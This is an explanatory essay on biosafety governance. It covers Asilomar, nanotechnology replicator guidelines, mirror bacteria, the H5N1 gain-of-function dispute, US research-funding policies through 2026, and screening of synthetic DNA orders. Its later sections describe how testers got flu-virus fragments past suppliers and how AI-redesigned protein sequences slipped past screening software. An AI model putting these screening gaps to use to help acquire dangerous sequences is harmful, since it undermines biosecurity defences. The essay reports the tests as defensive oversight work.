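All this concerned accidents. The organisers left biological warfare and the ethics of altering human genes off the meeting's agenda, and Berg and colleagues do not mention weapons in their statement. One reason was that four days was already short for agreeing on laboratory safety. Another was that President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons internationally, took effect in March 1975, a month after the meeting.

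The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's main sponsors, but it was secretly expanding its own weapons programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Leitenberg and Zilinskas (2012), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, describe an effort that employed tens of thousands of people and lasted until the Soviet Union collapsed. Its aims included producing bacteria resistant to antibiotics, which was close to the first type of experiment that the 1974 letter had asked everyone to defer. Soviet scientists had attended Asilomar, but this did not change the work in the secret laboratories.

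The guidelines could hardly have stopped this. A weapons laboratory doesn't apply for American grants, and somebody who wants *R* above 1 won't choose a weakened host. The reassuring evidence of the late 1970s has little bearing on a person who deliberately starts with a dangerous strain, because the Falmouth specialists asked whether a feeble strain could become dangerous by accident.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Ordinary containment would have helped protect people living nearby, even from a weapons programme. The government blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin did not admit that the military was responsible until 1992. A weapons programme can need accident rules more than anyone, but outsiders can't enforce them in a laboratory they don't know about.

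Putting weapons on the agenda would probably not have changed the Soviet programme. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors like those who check nuclear material, and a meeting of 140 biologists could not have provided them. The omission may have mattered more in the United States, where it helped establish a system in which review committees considered what might leak but seldom how someone might misuse the results. Nearly thirty years later, the National Research Council committee on biotechnology and terrorism still had to propose that the NIH's review system cover misuse as well.

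### Rules for machines that nobody had built

The recombinant DNA guidelines became a model for guidelines on molecular nanotechnology, the proposed use of tiny machines to build products molecule by molecule. The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986), where he also warned that machines able to copy themselves might spread like pollen and turn living things into more machines. People call this scenario "grey goo".

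The Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit that Drexler co-founded, held a workshop on the problem in 1999 and published its *Foresight Guidelines on Molecular Nanotechnology* in 2000. The drafters cited the NIH guidelines as an example of scientists regulating themselves. Their central rule was that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. In the formula, *R* should be zero outside the factory. They suggested making a device depend on a fuel or an artificial "vitamin" that doesn't occur in nature, much as χ1776 depended on laboratory food, or making it require broadcast instructions before each copy. They also discouraged designs that could mutate and evolve. A 2006 version added checklists for researchers, companies and governments to score their own conduct.

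Engineers have an advantage over biologists here, because a machine can't survive on its own unless somebody designs it to. Curtiss had to cripple an organism whose ancestors had survived for billions of years. But the guidelines were voluntary and, like Asilomar's, could not stop a designer who wanted a replicator to spread from building one that didn't need the vitamin.

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, thought that such rules fell far short. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (*Wired*, April 2000), he compared nuclear weapons with genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. A nuclear weapon requires rare materials and a large organisation, but the newer technologies might require mostly knowledge, so small groups or even individuals could use them. The products of these technologies might also replicate, and could then go on doing harm after their makers had stopped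 or died.

Joy's remedy was *relinquishment*, which meant giving up technologies that are too dangerous by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He argued that the alternative, building defences against hostile replicators, would also be dangerous, because a defensive system powerful enough to work might attack the wrong things. He cited the American decision to give up biological weapons as a precedent. He knew that relinquishment would need verification, and hoped that scientists would adopt a code of ethics and report colleagues who broke it.

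The Soviet programme weakens that precedent. After the United States gave up its weapons, the Soviet Union promised to do the same but kept its programme. No scientist exposed Biopreparat to the outside world until a senior one defected in 1989. The breadth of Joy's proposal was another difficulty. Genetics is also the source of insulin and vaccines, so many people would die if a large part of it were given up. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, objected that broad bans would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it. He accepted narrower relinquishment, and cited Foresight's ban on replicators that could survive in the wild as a good example.

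Drexler later moved away from the grey goo scenario. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that nanotechnology doesn't need free-living replicators. A desktop factory could make products, including the parts of another factory, with machinery that is fixed in place and can't move around or feed on plants. A self-sufficient replicator would be much harder to design and would bring little profit. Phoenix and Drexler still wanted governments to prohibit anything resembling one, but they considered deliberate abuse the greater problem. Weapons would be easier to build than grey goo and more likely to attract money, so they thought the subject belonged in discussions of military competition and arms control.

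Their argument depends on factories that nobody has built, and the chemist Richard Smalley maintained that the underlying machines were impossible. But it still shows a risk of writing rules very early. Within four years, the accident at the centre of Foresight's guidelines looked like the less important danger, even to the man who first described it.

### Mirror bacteria

A newer concern is *mirror bacteria*, which could cause harm through either accident or malice. Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, and the sugars in DNA are right-handed. In mirror bacteria, every such molecule would have the opposite form. Nobody has made such bacteria, and WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that evolution couldn't produce them from existing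 life, because it works in small steps and can't reverse all of an organism's molecules at once.

In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, December 2024), 38 scientists from several countries warned against making mirror bacteria. They reasoned that immune systems recognise invaders partly by molecular shape and might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria might be unable to attack it, and most antibiotics would not fit their targets. *R* could then stay above 1 in soil, crops, animals and people at the same time. A mirror bacterium might also find enough to eat, even though most food has the wrong handedness. BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* notes that *E. coli* can live on a range of compounds that have no handedness, and some bacteria need only simple chemicals such as carbon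 dioxide.

Adamala and colleagues concluded that unless compelling evidence shows the danger to be much smaller, nobody should create mirror organisms, "even those with engineered biocontainment measures". This breaks with Asilomar, where weakened strains were the main reason for letting work resume. A weakened mirror bacterium might be safe in careful hands, but making one would solve nearly all the problems of making a robust one, for malicious people too. The warning also carries some weight because Katarzyna Adamala had herself worked towards mirror cells, as Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports.

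The biochemist David Perrin is not convinced. He told BBC Science Focus that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also expects several common antibiotics to work, and thinks chemists could make mirror versions of others fairly easily. He considers drug-resistant natural pathogens a greater threat. The evidence so far leans against him on antibiotics. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), a survey for the magazine *The Biologist*, cites computer simulations in which few existing drugs would be effective, though simulations are weaker evidence than tests. The immune question is more open. *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the National Academies' summary of a September 2025 workshop, reports that speakers held widely differing views on it, and that one said significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking. Researchers can study much of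 this with mirror molecules alone, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, is offering grants for such experiments.

The uncertainty matters less because the benefits of mirror bacteria are small. Mirror molecules may make good drugs, since the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can produce them without a living cell. WHO sees few foreseeable benefits in the organisms beyond scientific curiosity. Mirror bacteria are therefore a much better candidate for relinquishment than anything as broad as Joy's list, because scientists can still develop the drugs without the bacteria.

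Most bodies that have taken a position therefore oppose creating mirror life itself, at least for now. Participants at a 2025 conference held for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary signed a statement against creating it unless research convincingly shows that the risks would not be severe. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium, and several American funders have ruled out paying for the work. As recently as 2019, Ireland recalls, the US National Science Foundation granted $4 million towards mirror cells. In February 2026, however, WHO did not call for a ban, but offered governments its general framework for reviewing risky research. Ireland reported that no moratorium was in place as of that month.

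The harder disagreement is over where scientists should stop on the way to a mirror bacterium, and much of it concerns the mirror ribosome. A ribosome is the part of a cell that assembles proteins. A mirror version would make mirror drugs cheaper to produce, but would also bring a mirror cell closer. Some scientists want to forbid making one. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience would rather nobody made one, but could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell. Sebastian Oehm, a co-author of the warning whose own company works on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that the line should be well short of the final bad outcome, because otherwise even a small overstep would be disastrous. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, proposes a global forum to define such red lines. *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), from the Geneva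 foundation GESDA, describes a panel that year at which Gérard Escher, an adviser to the foundation, argued for keeping them few and narrow.

There is probably time to settle this. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, November 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, puts the creation of mirror life 10 to 30 years away, if it proves possible. But another RAND study, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), argues that governments can't use the time as the NIH did, by starting with rules and adjusting them with experience. There may be few reliable warning signs, it notes, and the first successful experiment might also be the moment when containment becomes impossible. Scientists at Asilomar could learn from harmless strains, but the informative experiment with mirror bacteria would be to create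 them, which nobody should do.

Kalra and colleagues also consider the military motive, which the organisers of Asilomar set aside. A government might pursue mirror life in the mistaken belief that it could control the result as a weapon. They advise the United States to work openly with China and other scientific powers, to add monitoring and verification, and to commit never to build mirror life, even if it suspects that somebody else is trying. They argue that secret American research would only encourage the competition it was meant to guard against. This advice is sensible if a mirror bacterium would be as dangerous to its owner as to the enemy, because a country would then gain no advantage by having one too. It is less useful against someone who doesn't mind dying. Signatories of the 2025 statement, writing in Think Global Health, conceded that once the technology is feasible, it is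 hard to see how anyone could stop a sufficiently motivated bad actor.

Proposals for enforcement are still at an early stage. Some experts suggest banning mirror cells under the Biological Weapons Convention, which already forbids biological weapons of any origin but allows research for peaceful purposes. Others would limit what DNA manufacturers may sell, so that a customer could buy a few mirror genes but nothing close to a whole genome. Controlling suppliers is more promising here than with ordinary DNA, because nobody can extract mirror DNA from a living thing. This advantage may not last, because chemists have already made mirror enzymes that copy mirror DNA, and a laboratory that has them needs to order less.

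## The bird flu experiments and the rules on dangerous research

At Asilomar, biologists agreed to put risky DNA into bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. In 2011, by contrast, two teams of virologists gave a deadly flu virus an ability that nobody had observed in it in nature. Biologists call experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties *gain-of-function research*, and most of it is routine. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) explain in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* that laboratories use such techniques all the time to find out what a gene does. The dispute is about the few experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous.

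People rarely catch H5N1 bird flu and hardly ever pass it on, but about 60% of the known patients had died. Mild cases often go unrecorded, so the true proportion is probably lower. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each produced a form of H5N1 that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for people. The NIH had funded both teams.

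Until then, nobody knew whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. The experiments suggested that it could, which strengthened the case for preparing vaccines. The teams also hoped that health officials who knew which changes mattered could look for them in samples from birds and patients.

Critics feared that a hostile government or group would copy the work, or that a laboratory worker would catch the virus and start a pandemic. Estimates of the accident risk differed enormously. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby calculated that each year of such work in one laboratory had a 0.01 to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic. Ten laboratories working for ten years would have a total risk of roughly 1 to 10%. Fouchier replied that, with his precautions, this would happen less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby had used accident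 records from American high-containment laboratories in general, and Fouchier argued that his own was much safer. It may well have been, but 33 billion years is longer than the age of the universe, and a risk that low is hard to believe for any laboratory run by people.

### The board's two decisions

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, to review both papers before publication. Official statements in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) show that its members were alarmed. In late 2011 they agreed unanimously that the journals should print the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let somebody repeat the work. The journals did not have to follow this recommendation, which the members called unprecedented in the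 life sciences.

In January 2012 the researchers announced that they would stop this kind of work for 60 days to allow an international discussion, but they did not resume for a year, as Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. Meanwhile Fouchier and Kawaoka presented unpublished data at a WHO meeting and revised their papers, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), it now voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further clarification.

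The 12 members in the majority thought that Fouchier's altered viruses were not both airborne and highly lethal, so the paper would not help anyone do harm in the near term. CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* reports that the revised version made clear that the airborne viruses had not killed the ferrets. The 6 in the minority, who had read the same manuscript, thought that the altered viruses looked as dangerous as the original strain and that a malicious reader could use the paper directly.

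They also disagreed about the benefits. New evidence from the field had persuaded the majority that knowing the specific changes could improve surveillance and the choice of vaccines. The minority answered that wild viruses might evolve differently, so health officials who focused on the laboratory's changes might miss the ones that mattered. They also thought existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible flu before it spread.

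Diplomacy was one reason to publish. Countries with bird flu outbreaks supply the virus samples that researchers elsewhere study, and in 2011 WHO's members had only just agreed, after years of negotiation, on how to share the samples and the benefits from them. The majority worried that if the work wasn't published, these countries would think the United States was holding back useful results.

The majority still advised Fouchier to leave out anything that would help somebody combine the two dangerous properties. The US health secretary accepted the board's advice in April, and both papers were in print by the end of June. The Dutch government had meanwhile treated Fouchier's manuscript as a dual-use export, so he needed a licence to send it to the journal *Science* in Washington.

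### The trouble with withholding results

Those who wanted to keep the details secret had no good way to withhold them from terrorists while sharing them with flu researchers and health officials in many countries. The government said in December 2011 that it was working on a system to do this, but in March 2012 the board still found a "critical need" for one and noted that many of the difficulties were legal. Under American policy since 1985, the government either classifies research or leaves it open, and classification would have shut out many of the foreign officials who needed the results.

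Much of the sensitive information was already out. Both teams had used well-known techniques, and colleagues and reviewers had seen the drafts. One of the most useful things for an imitator to know was that the experiment could work, and the board had wanted to announce that from the start. Since two teams had succeeded at about the same time, suppressing their papers would probably have delayed a third team but not stopped it.

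A delay can still be useful if vaccines improve in the meantime. According to a Nature News report that SEJ (2012) carried, the board also wanted a delay because it feared that full publication would draw more laboratories into the field and make an accident more likely, a risk that exists even if no reader intends harm.

But the board itself said that once a manuscript is finished, it is late to intervene. If a funder declines to pay for an experiment before anyone has done it, there may be no result to hide. A funding rule can keep honest scientists from doing the hardest part of a terrorist's work for him, though it can't stop him from trying to do it himself.

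### American rules from 2012 to 2025

All the American policies since then have been conditions of federal funding, and they differ mainly in what triggers them and what happens next.

| Year | What brings a project under the rule | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, extended in 2014 | One of 15 listed agents and toxins, together with one of seven types of experiment | Review, and a plan to reduce the risk |
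| 2014 | Work likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | A pause in new funding |
| 2017 | Work likely to create an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic | Review by a health department panel |
| 2024 (rescinded) | Broader categories of agents, or an enhanced pandemic pathogen | Review, stricter for pandemic pathogens |
| 2025 | Any agent, if one of seven outcomes could do serious harm to society | Suspension until a new policy is ready |
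| 2026 | The same | A funding ban, with independent review of doubtful cases |

The 2012 policy came out on 29 March, the day the board began its second meeting on bird flu. The 2014 pause followed a series of accidents in federal laboratories. In one, workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1 and shipped the mixture to another laboratory, where chickens unexpectedly died.

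In 2017 the government replaced the pause with a review panel in the Department of Health and Human Services. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, writes that the panel reviewed only "a handful" of experiments and let almost all go ahead unchanged. The panel could review only what the funding agencies sent it, and it never saw the NIH-funded experiments on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Critics considered those experiments an obvious case for review, but NIH officials said they did not meet the definition of research that required it.

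The small number of reviews might mean that few experiments were dangerous. It might equally mean that agencies are poor judges of whether the projects they want to fund need outside review. Outsiders couldn't tell which, because nobody independent checked the projects that the agencies didn't send for review.

The Covid-19 pandemic made the subject far more political, because people disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory or from animals. It also exposed a flaw in the rules, which concentrated on pathogens that kill a large share of the people they infect. Covid kills a small share but infects enormous numbers. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) report that the advisory board proposed widening the review to cover such cases.

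The May 2024 policy widened the scope of oversight. ASCP's *White House Announces Tighter Regulations For Research On Dangerous Microbes And Toxins* (2024) notes that the policy replaced the short list of pathogens with broad categories and added threats to crops and livestock. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus but regretted how little the public would learn about risky projects.

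In October 2024 Gillum and colleagues held a two-day workshop on the policy with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers, the people who would have had to apply it. The participants supported the policy's aims, but found its key terms so unclear that one university might approve a project that another would stop. One participant said that those in charge "literally don't know how to apply this". They also feared that risky work would move to places the policy did not cover. President Trump rescinded the policy in May 2025, the month it was due to take effect.

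His executive order suspended federally funded work that met a new, broad definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, and ended federal funding for such research in "countries of concern", including China. It gave the White House science office until early September to write a permanent policy, which came almost eleven months late. The order also called for a new policy on orders of synthetic DNA.

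In the meantime, the NIH had to decide which projects to suspend, and in July 2025 it announced 40. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*, about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. Britschgi found that almost none involved viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a fierce critic of gain-of-function research, accused the NIH's virology staff of not reporting their dangerous projects. He offered no proof that they did this deliberately, but a list with so much tuberculosis and so little flu is hard to defend as a way to prevent pandemics.

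### The policy of July 2026

The United States Government (2026) released its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* on 28 July. It replaces all the earlier policies and forbids federal funding for *dangerous gain-of-function research*. To fall under the ban, work with a biological agent must seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms;
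- disrupting a beneficial immune response to it, or the effect of a vaccine;
- making it resistant to useful treatments or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- creating or rebuilding an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

The ban applies only if the work could also cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that hospitals can't handle or heavy losses in farming. Without this condition, the ban would cover a large part of ordinary microbiology.

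The seven outcomes are almost the same as the seven types of experiment in the 2012 policy. The big changes are that they now apply to any agent instead of just 15, and that the government refuses to fund the work instead of asking for a plan.

The policy also has a category between banned and ordinary research, called *potential* dangerous gain-of-function research. It covers experiments where experts would expect such an outcome with "non-trivial likelihood". An agency may fund these experiments only after a new independent body has reviewed them, and the plan for each must include changes that keep it from falling under the ban. The policy doesn't define "substantial risk" or "non-trivial likelihood" numerically, so much will depend on who sits on the body.

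Before they apply for funding, researchers judge in writing whether their project might meet the definition of dangerous research. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at their institution helps them weigh its risks and benefits. The independent body then has about 90 days to advise the funding agency, or 30 for urgent cases. It may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers report nothing dangerous. If an experiment already under way turns out to meet the definition, the researcher must stop at once and notify the funder within 24 hours.

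Anyone who breaks the rules can lose current grants and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years, and the government may also hold their employer responsible. Few university laboratories could stay open after losing that much funding. The same penalty applies to failing to recognise and report unexpected dangerous results, which should make researchers careful but might also make them avoid this kind of research.

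Abroad, the policy forbids funding for any life-science research in a country of concern, or by institutions or individuals of concern, however harmless the experiment. Before funding potentially threatening work in other countries, the agency must determine that local oversight meets American standards. Other international collaboration can continue.

The rules still largely do not cover privately funded research. A university that takes federal money must examine all its life-science projects and report the dangerous ones every year, whoever pays for them. A company that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to do the same, much as the NIH's 1976 guidelines did not bind companies without grants. The government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to go further. In an opinion piece summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, critics of the 2024 policy had already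 urged Congress to close the same gap.

The policy is much less strict about computational work. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even software that designs new forms of biological agents, unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make a computer-designed organism. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor other developments where AI and biology meet.

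There is a reasonable case for drawing the line there, since a design on a screen can't infect anybody and a ban on modelling would cover a lot of vaccine research. But the bird flu dispute was also about information, and the policy lists an "information hazard" as one of the serious consequences. If one team publishes a dangerous design and another builds it with private money, the funding ban stops neither. The advisory board had been discussing the risks of such software since at least 2022, so a monitoring group is a modest result.

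### Lists of agents and judgements about consequences

A list of agents is easy to apply. A biosafety officer can check it in a minute, and two universities will reach the same answer. But it covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of. The 2012 list included no coronaviruses, although SARS had killed nearly 800 people less than ten years earlier.

A rule based on an experiment's consequences covers a new pathogen as soon as it is discovered, but it requires researchers to forecast their results. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objected in the *Science* report that researchers can't always predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. Fouchier and Kawaoka are a partial exception, because they set out to make H5N1 transmissible and would have had little trouble forecasting that result. The rule should work best on such deliberate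 attempts, which are also the experiments that worry people most.

The suspended tuberculosis projects show the opposite error, in which officials apply a broad definition to work unlikely to start an epidemic. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the official summary, promises "a single, clear standard". Lipsitch, who has campaigned for stricter controls since the bird flu experiments, doubts it, and says in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) that agencies could apply the policy too loosely or too strictly.

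The two approaches can work together. A published list of examples, both forbidden and allowed, would settle the easy cases, and only the rest would need a judgement about consequences. The participants in Gillum's workshop asked for practical examples of this kind in 2024.

### Virologists and their critics

Many virologists think a ban is dangerous. Barclay, a virologist at Imperial College London, argues in *Establishing a blueprint for safe biosecurity research* that tracing how an animal virus might adapt to people helps health systems prepare. Scientists can study some of this adaptation in harmless substitutes, but Gillum and colleagues cite virologists who warn that substitutes often behave differently from the real virus.

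The American Society for Microbiology said that the 2026 policy would impede the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in the CIDRAP News article *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting research. Gronvall said she thought the policy was meant to "put a chill" on all research connected with infectious disease. The government says it will continue to support vaccines, treatments and diagnostics, and the policy says that reviewers should weigh such benefits. This will reassure laboratories only if the reviewers' decisions are predictable.

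People who want stricter limits have long complained that the agencies supervise research they also fund. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) describes a bill in Congress that would take the power to fund gain-of-function research away from the NIH. The new review body answers part of this complaint, and the NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote that agencies will no longer review their own work. But the agencies will still set up the body, and its verdict is only a recommendation to them. Researchers and agencies will also still decide which projects look dangerous enough to send to the body, which was the weak point of the 2017 panel. The audits are the main protection against the same weakness.

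NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the notice that accompanied the policy, keeps the suspended projects on hold until the review body exists and the agencies have issued their guidance. The policy allows 90 days to set up the body. It gives two different deadlines for the guidance, 120 days in one passage and 180 in another. Once the body is working, it must publish an annual report on its recommendations, so outsiders will at least know how many it makes.

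## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A funding ban doesn't affect people who pay for their own experiments, but they will probably still have to buy DNA. Biologists once needed a sample of an organism to work with its genes. Now they can send a sequence to a supplier, which makes the DNA and posts it to them. DNA is a chain of four types of unit called *nucleotides*, usually written as letters, and a machine can join them in any order the customer wants. Suppliers also make RNA, a related molecule in which flu and many other viruses store their genes. Official documents use the term "nucleic acid synthesis" because DNA and RNA are both nucleic acids.

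Nearly all of the trade in synthetic DNA is useful. Researchers order genes to find out what they do, and to develop vaccines, tests and treatments. When a new virus appears, they can start on a vaccine as soon as somebody publishes its sequence, without waiting for a sample. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, notes that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention built a synthetic version of the Ebola virus to test more quickly whether the treatments in use worked. Staff of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds work on DNA security, wrote the paper.

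A malicious person might want to build a virus too. Scientists first made poliovirus from synthetic material in 2002, and *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the efforts to prevent misuse back to that experiment. IFP estimates that the experiment cost $300,000 and that the equivalent DNA would now cost less than $1,000. Nobody is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA.

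Sentinel Bio's staff and their research partners compared more than 200 points at which somebody could try to stop a biological attack, including the sale of pipettes, and judged synthetic DNA the most promising. Almost every way of engineering a dangerous pathogen requires it. A DNA supplier can also tell much more about an order's purpose than a pipette seller can, because the supplier sees the sequence as well as the customer's name. Gene-length DNA is hard to make well, so only about 200 companies worldwide sell it. About 33% of them are in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union.

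### How a supplier screens an order

Suppose a university laboratory orders a 1,000-letter gene from a dangerous virus to develop a vaccine. The supplier first checks the customer. Its staff confirm that the laboratory exists and that the person ordering works there, and they may look up the person's publications and search sanctions lists. Checking customers used to be the expensive part of screening. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate.

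Software then compares the order with *sequences of concern*, which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. It checks the order piece by piece so that it doesn't miss a dangerous stretch inside a long harmless one. The American rules of 2024 required the software to examine every stretch of 200 letters (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). An order of 1,000 letters contains 801 such stretches, which overlap. If the software examines stretches of 50 letters instead, there are 951, and it can recognise smaller fragments. It will probably also raise more false alarms, because harmless organisms share many short stretches with their dangerous relatives.

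The vaccine laboratory's order will match, as it should. A match doesn't show that the customer means harm, so a member of staff follows up, for example by asking what the gene is for and whether the university has approved the project. If the answers are satisfactory, the supplier ships the DNA. Otherwise it refuses the order and may report the customer to the police, usually the FBI in the United States.

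The supplier also keeps a record of the order. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a group of American researchers and companies, counts record-keeping and reports to the police as parts of screening, alongside checks on customers and sequences (EBRC, 2025). Investigators can later use the record to trace DNA to its buyer, even if the order looked harmless when it arrived, though a record can't stop a shipment.

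### From voluntary screening to a funding condition

Suppliers began screening before any government asked them to. In 2009 several of them founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen both orders and customers. The US government issued its first guidance, which was voluntary, in 2010. By 2025 the consortium had 40 members in 10 countries, according to *Protecting DNA Data Storage*, a talk by the head of biosecurity at the supplier Twist Bioscience (Diggans, 2025). They make up at most a fifth of the companies in IFP's count but include some of the largest.

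A company that screens orders pays for the precaution, but the benefit goes mostly to strangers, which is why more companies didn't join. The same problem applied to laser enrichment of uranium. Screening costs money and loses some impatient customers, while a supplier that skips it can charge a little less. Without records, it would also be hard to prove afterwards which supplier's DNA an attacker had used.

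In 2023 the US health department revised its guidance, which remained voluntary. According to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from the department's preparedness office, the new version covered every sequence that makes a toxin or helps an organism cause disease, whether or not the organism was on an official list. It recommended examining stretches of 50 letters, and it advised customers as well as manufacturers of *benchtop synthesizers*, machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory.

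The 2024 framework made screening a condition of federal research money for the first time. Scientists could use their grants to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed it, and the length of the stretches checked was to fall from 200 letters to 50 in October 2026. But suppliers certified their own compliance. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that this allowed dangerous gaps, and asked for audits and surprise tests. The first parts of the framework were to take effect on 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Nine days later, the executive order that suspended dangerous gain-of-function research also required officials to revise or replace the framework.

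### Tests of the suppliers and their software

By then there was good evidence that voluntary screening did not work well. In October 2023, with the FBI's approval, a team led by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, from 38 suppliers. *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences* (Esvelt, 2024), his testimony to a Senate committee, reports that 36 of them shipped DNA. Together the shipments contained enough to make the virus three times over. The customer had no connection to flu research and claimed to work for an organisation that did no laboratory experiments, so the checks on both customers and sequences had failed.

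DC Journal reports that 12 of the 13 consortium members in the test were among those that shipped. This is the worst part of the result, because these companies had promised to screen. None of them broke the law, because no law required screening. Esvelt told the senators that the consortium itself had asked Congress for regulation.

Experts argued about the method, and one test with one virus can't give a reliable failure rate for the whole industry. IFP says several unpublished studies, designed with help from industry and government, still support the general finding. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes one such project, planned for 2024 and 2025, which would vary the customer and the danger of the sequence to find which part of the process fails. Sentinel Bio's staff had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to their shared office,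 and nobody asked them any questions.

A study led by Microsoft in 2025 tested the screening software instead of the companies. AI tools can change much of a protein's sequence in ways that may preserve its function, so software that looks for similarity to known dangers might miss the new version. The researchers used such tools to produce more than 76,000 DNA sequences based on 72 dangerous proteins, and ran them through the software of four providers. According to Particle.news' *AI-Designed Sequences Expose Screening Weaknesses*, the software had trouble detecting them. After the researchers told the industry in confidence, some providers repaired or rebuilt their systems, and detection rose to about 97% of the variants that seemed likely to work.

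The researchers did not make any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed 3% would have been dangerous. This was a much easier case for disclosure than the bird flu papers, because the people who needed to know were a few software providers, who could act on the problem before anyone else read about it.

A follow-up tested whether the repaired software could still recognise redesigned proteins from small fragments. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, reports that two of four repaired tools reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes. The other two improved after an upgrade. A 50-nucleotide standard is therefore feasible, at least with good software. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, still thinks the field urgently needs methods that don't rely on comparing sequences.

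Screening could also use watermarks. *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats, describes a Google DeepMind prototype that marks AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. A supplier could then recognise designs made with tools that have safeguards. This would speed up legitimate orders, but a missing watermark would prove little, since older tools don't add one.

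### The national policy of November 2026

The White House published its replacement for the 2024 framework on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline in the executive order. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* summarises the new duties. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified "Adherent Suppliers". These suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

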